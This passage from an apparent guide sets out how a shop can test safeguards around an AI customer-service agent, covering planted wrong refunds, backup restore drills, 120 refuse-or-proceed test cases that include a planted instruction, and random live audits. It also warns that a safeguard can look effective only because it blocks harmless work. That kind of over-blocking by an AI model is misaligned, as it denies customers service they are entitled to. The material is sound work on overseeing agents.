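Most of the 94,000 tasks would contain no harm and so provide almost no information about the safeguard. The trial needs about 70 harmful events in total, which the shop can create itself. If its current gate misses half of all wrong refunds and a new one is expected to miss a quarter, then by the same formula about 55 planted wrong refunds for each version would be enough to detect the difference. The shop can run these tests in an afternoon.

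Planting errors shows only what share of them a gate catches. The shop still has to estimate how often the agent makes real mistakes, which may be harder to spot than the ones staff invent. Copying past mistakes can make the planted errors more realistic.

A restore drill takes even less effort, because a fault in a backup usually shows up every time, so one attempt to restore a skipped table will reveal that it is missing. Many of the failures that Waghmare and Sufi found were of this kind, and when they repeated all their Git and database tests from the start, the results were identical. The drill also needs to include changes that someone else made after the agent's mistake, to check that the restore keeps them. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could resume after Cordon rolled back their work, and all 15 checks passed, though the checks covered only local state.

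Drills test recovery directly, and recovery determines how much of the loss becomes permanent. But they can't show how often the shop will need its backups, or whether anyone will notice the damage before the backups expire.

### A minimum test plan for the shop

1. Before launch, restore a deleted account, a batch of wrong addresses and the whole database into a separate copy, with new orders placed after each mistake. Record the time taken and any lost orders, and repeat the drill every month.
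2. Build a set of 60 cases in which the right answer is to refuse or ask, and 60 similar ones in which the agent should go ahead. Include the customer with two orders, the father and son, a planted instruction and a false complaint. Use a copy of the shop's systems that can't send emails or pay money.
3. Run all 120 cases whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or a rule changes, and compare the results with the previous version. The harmless cases will show whether a safeguard catches more mistakes only because it blocks everything.
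4. Each week, have staff check 100 live cases chosen at random, including ones that no safeguard flagged. This takes about eight hours. After a year, if 52 of the 5,200 cases were wrong, the shop would know that its error rate is between about 0.8% and 1.3%.
5. When adding a safeguard that might annoy customers or staff, turn it on for a random half of customers. Assigning by customer instead of by case keeps one person from meeting both versions. A few weeks will show its effect on prompts and harmless blocks, though not on rare losses.
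6. Report the six measures every month, with the number of cases behind each. Decide in advance what will suspend a tool. If a restore drill fails, for example, the agent should lose `close_account` until staff have fixed the backup and repeated the drill.
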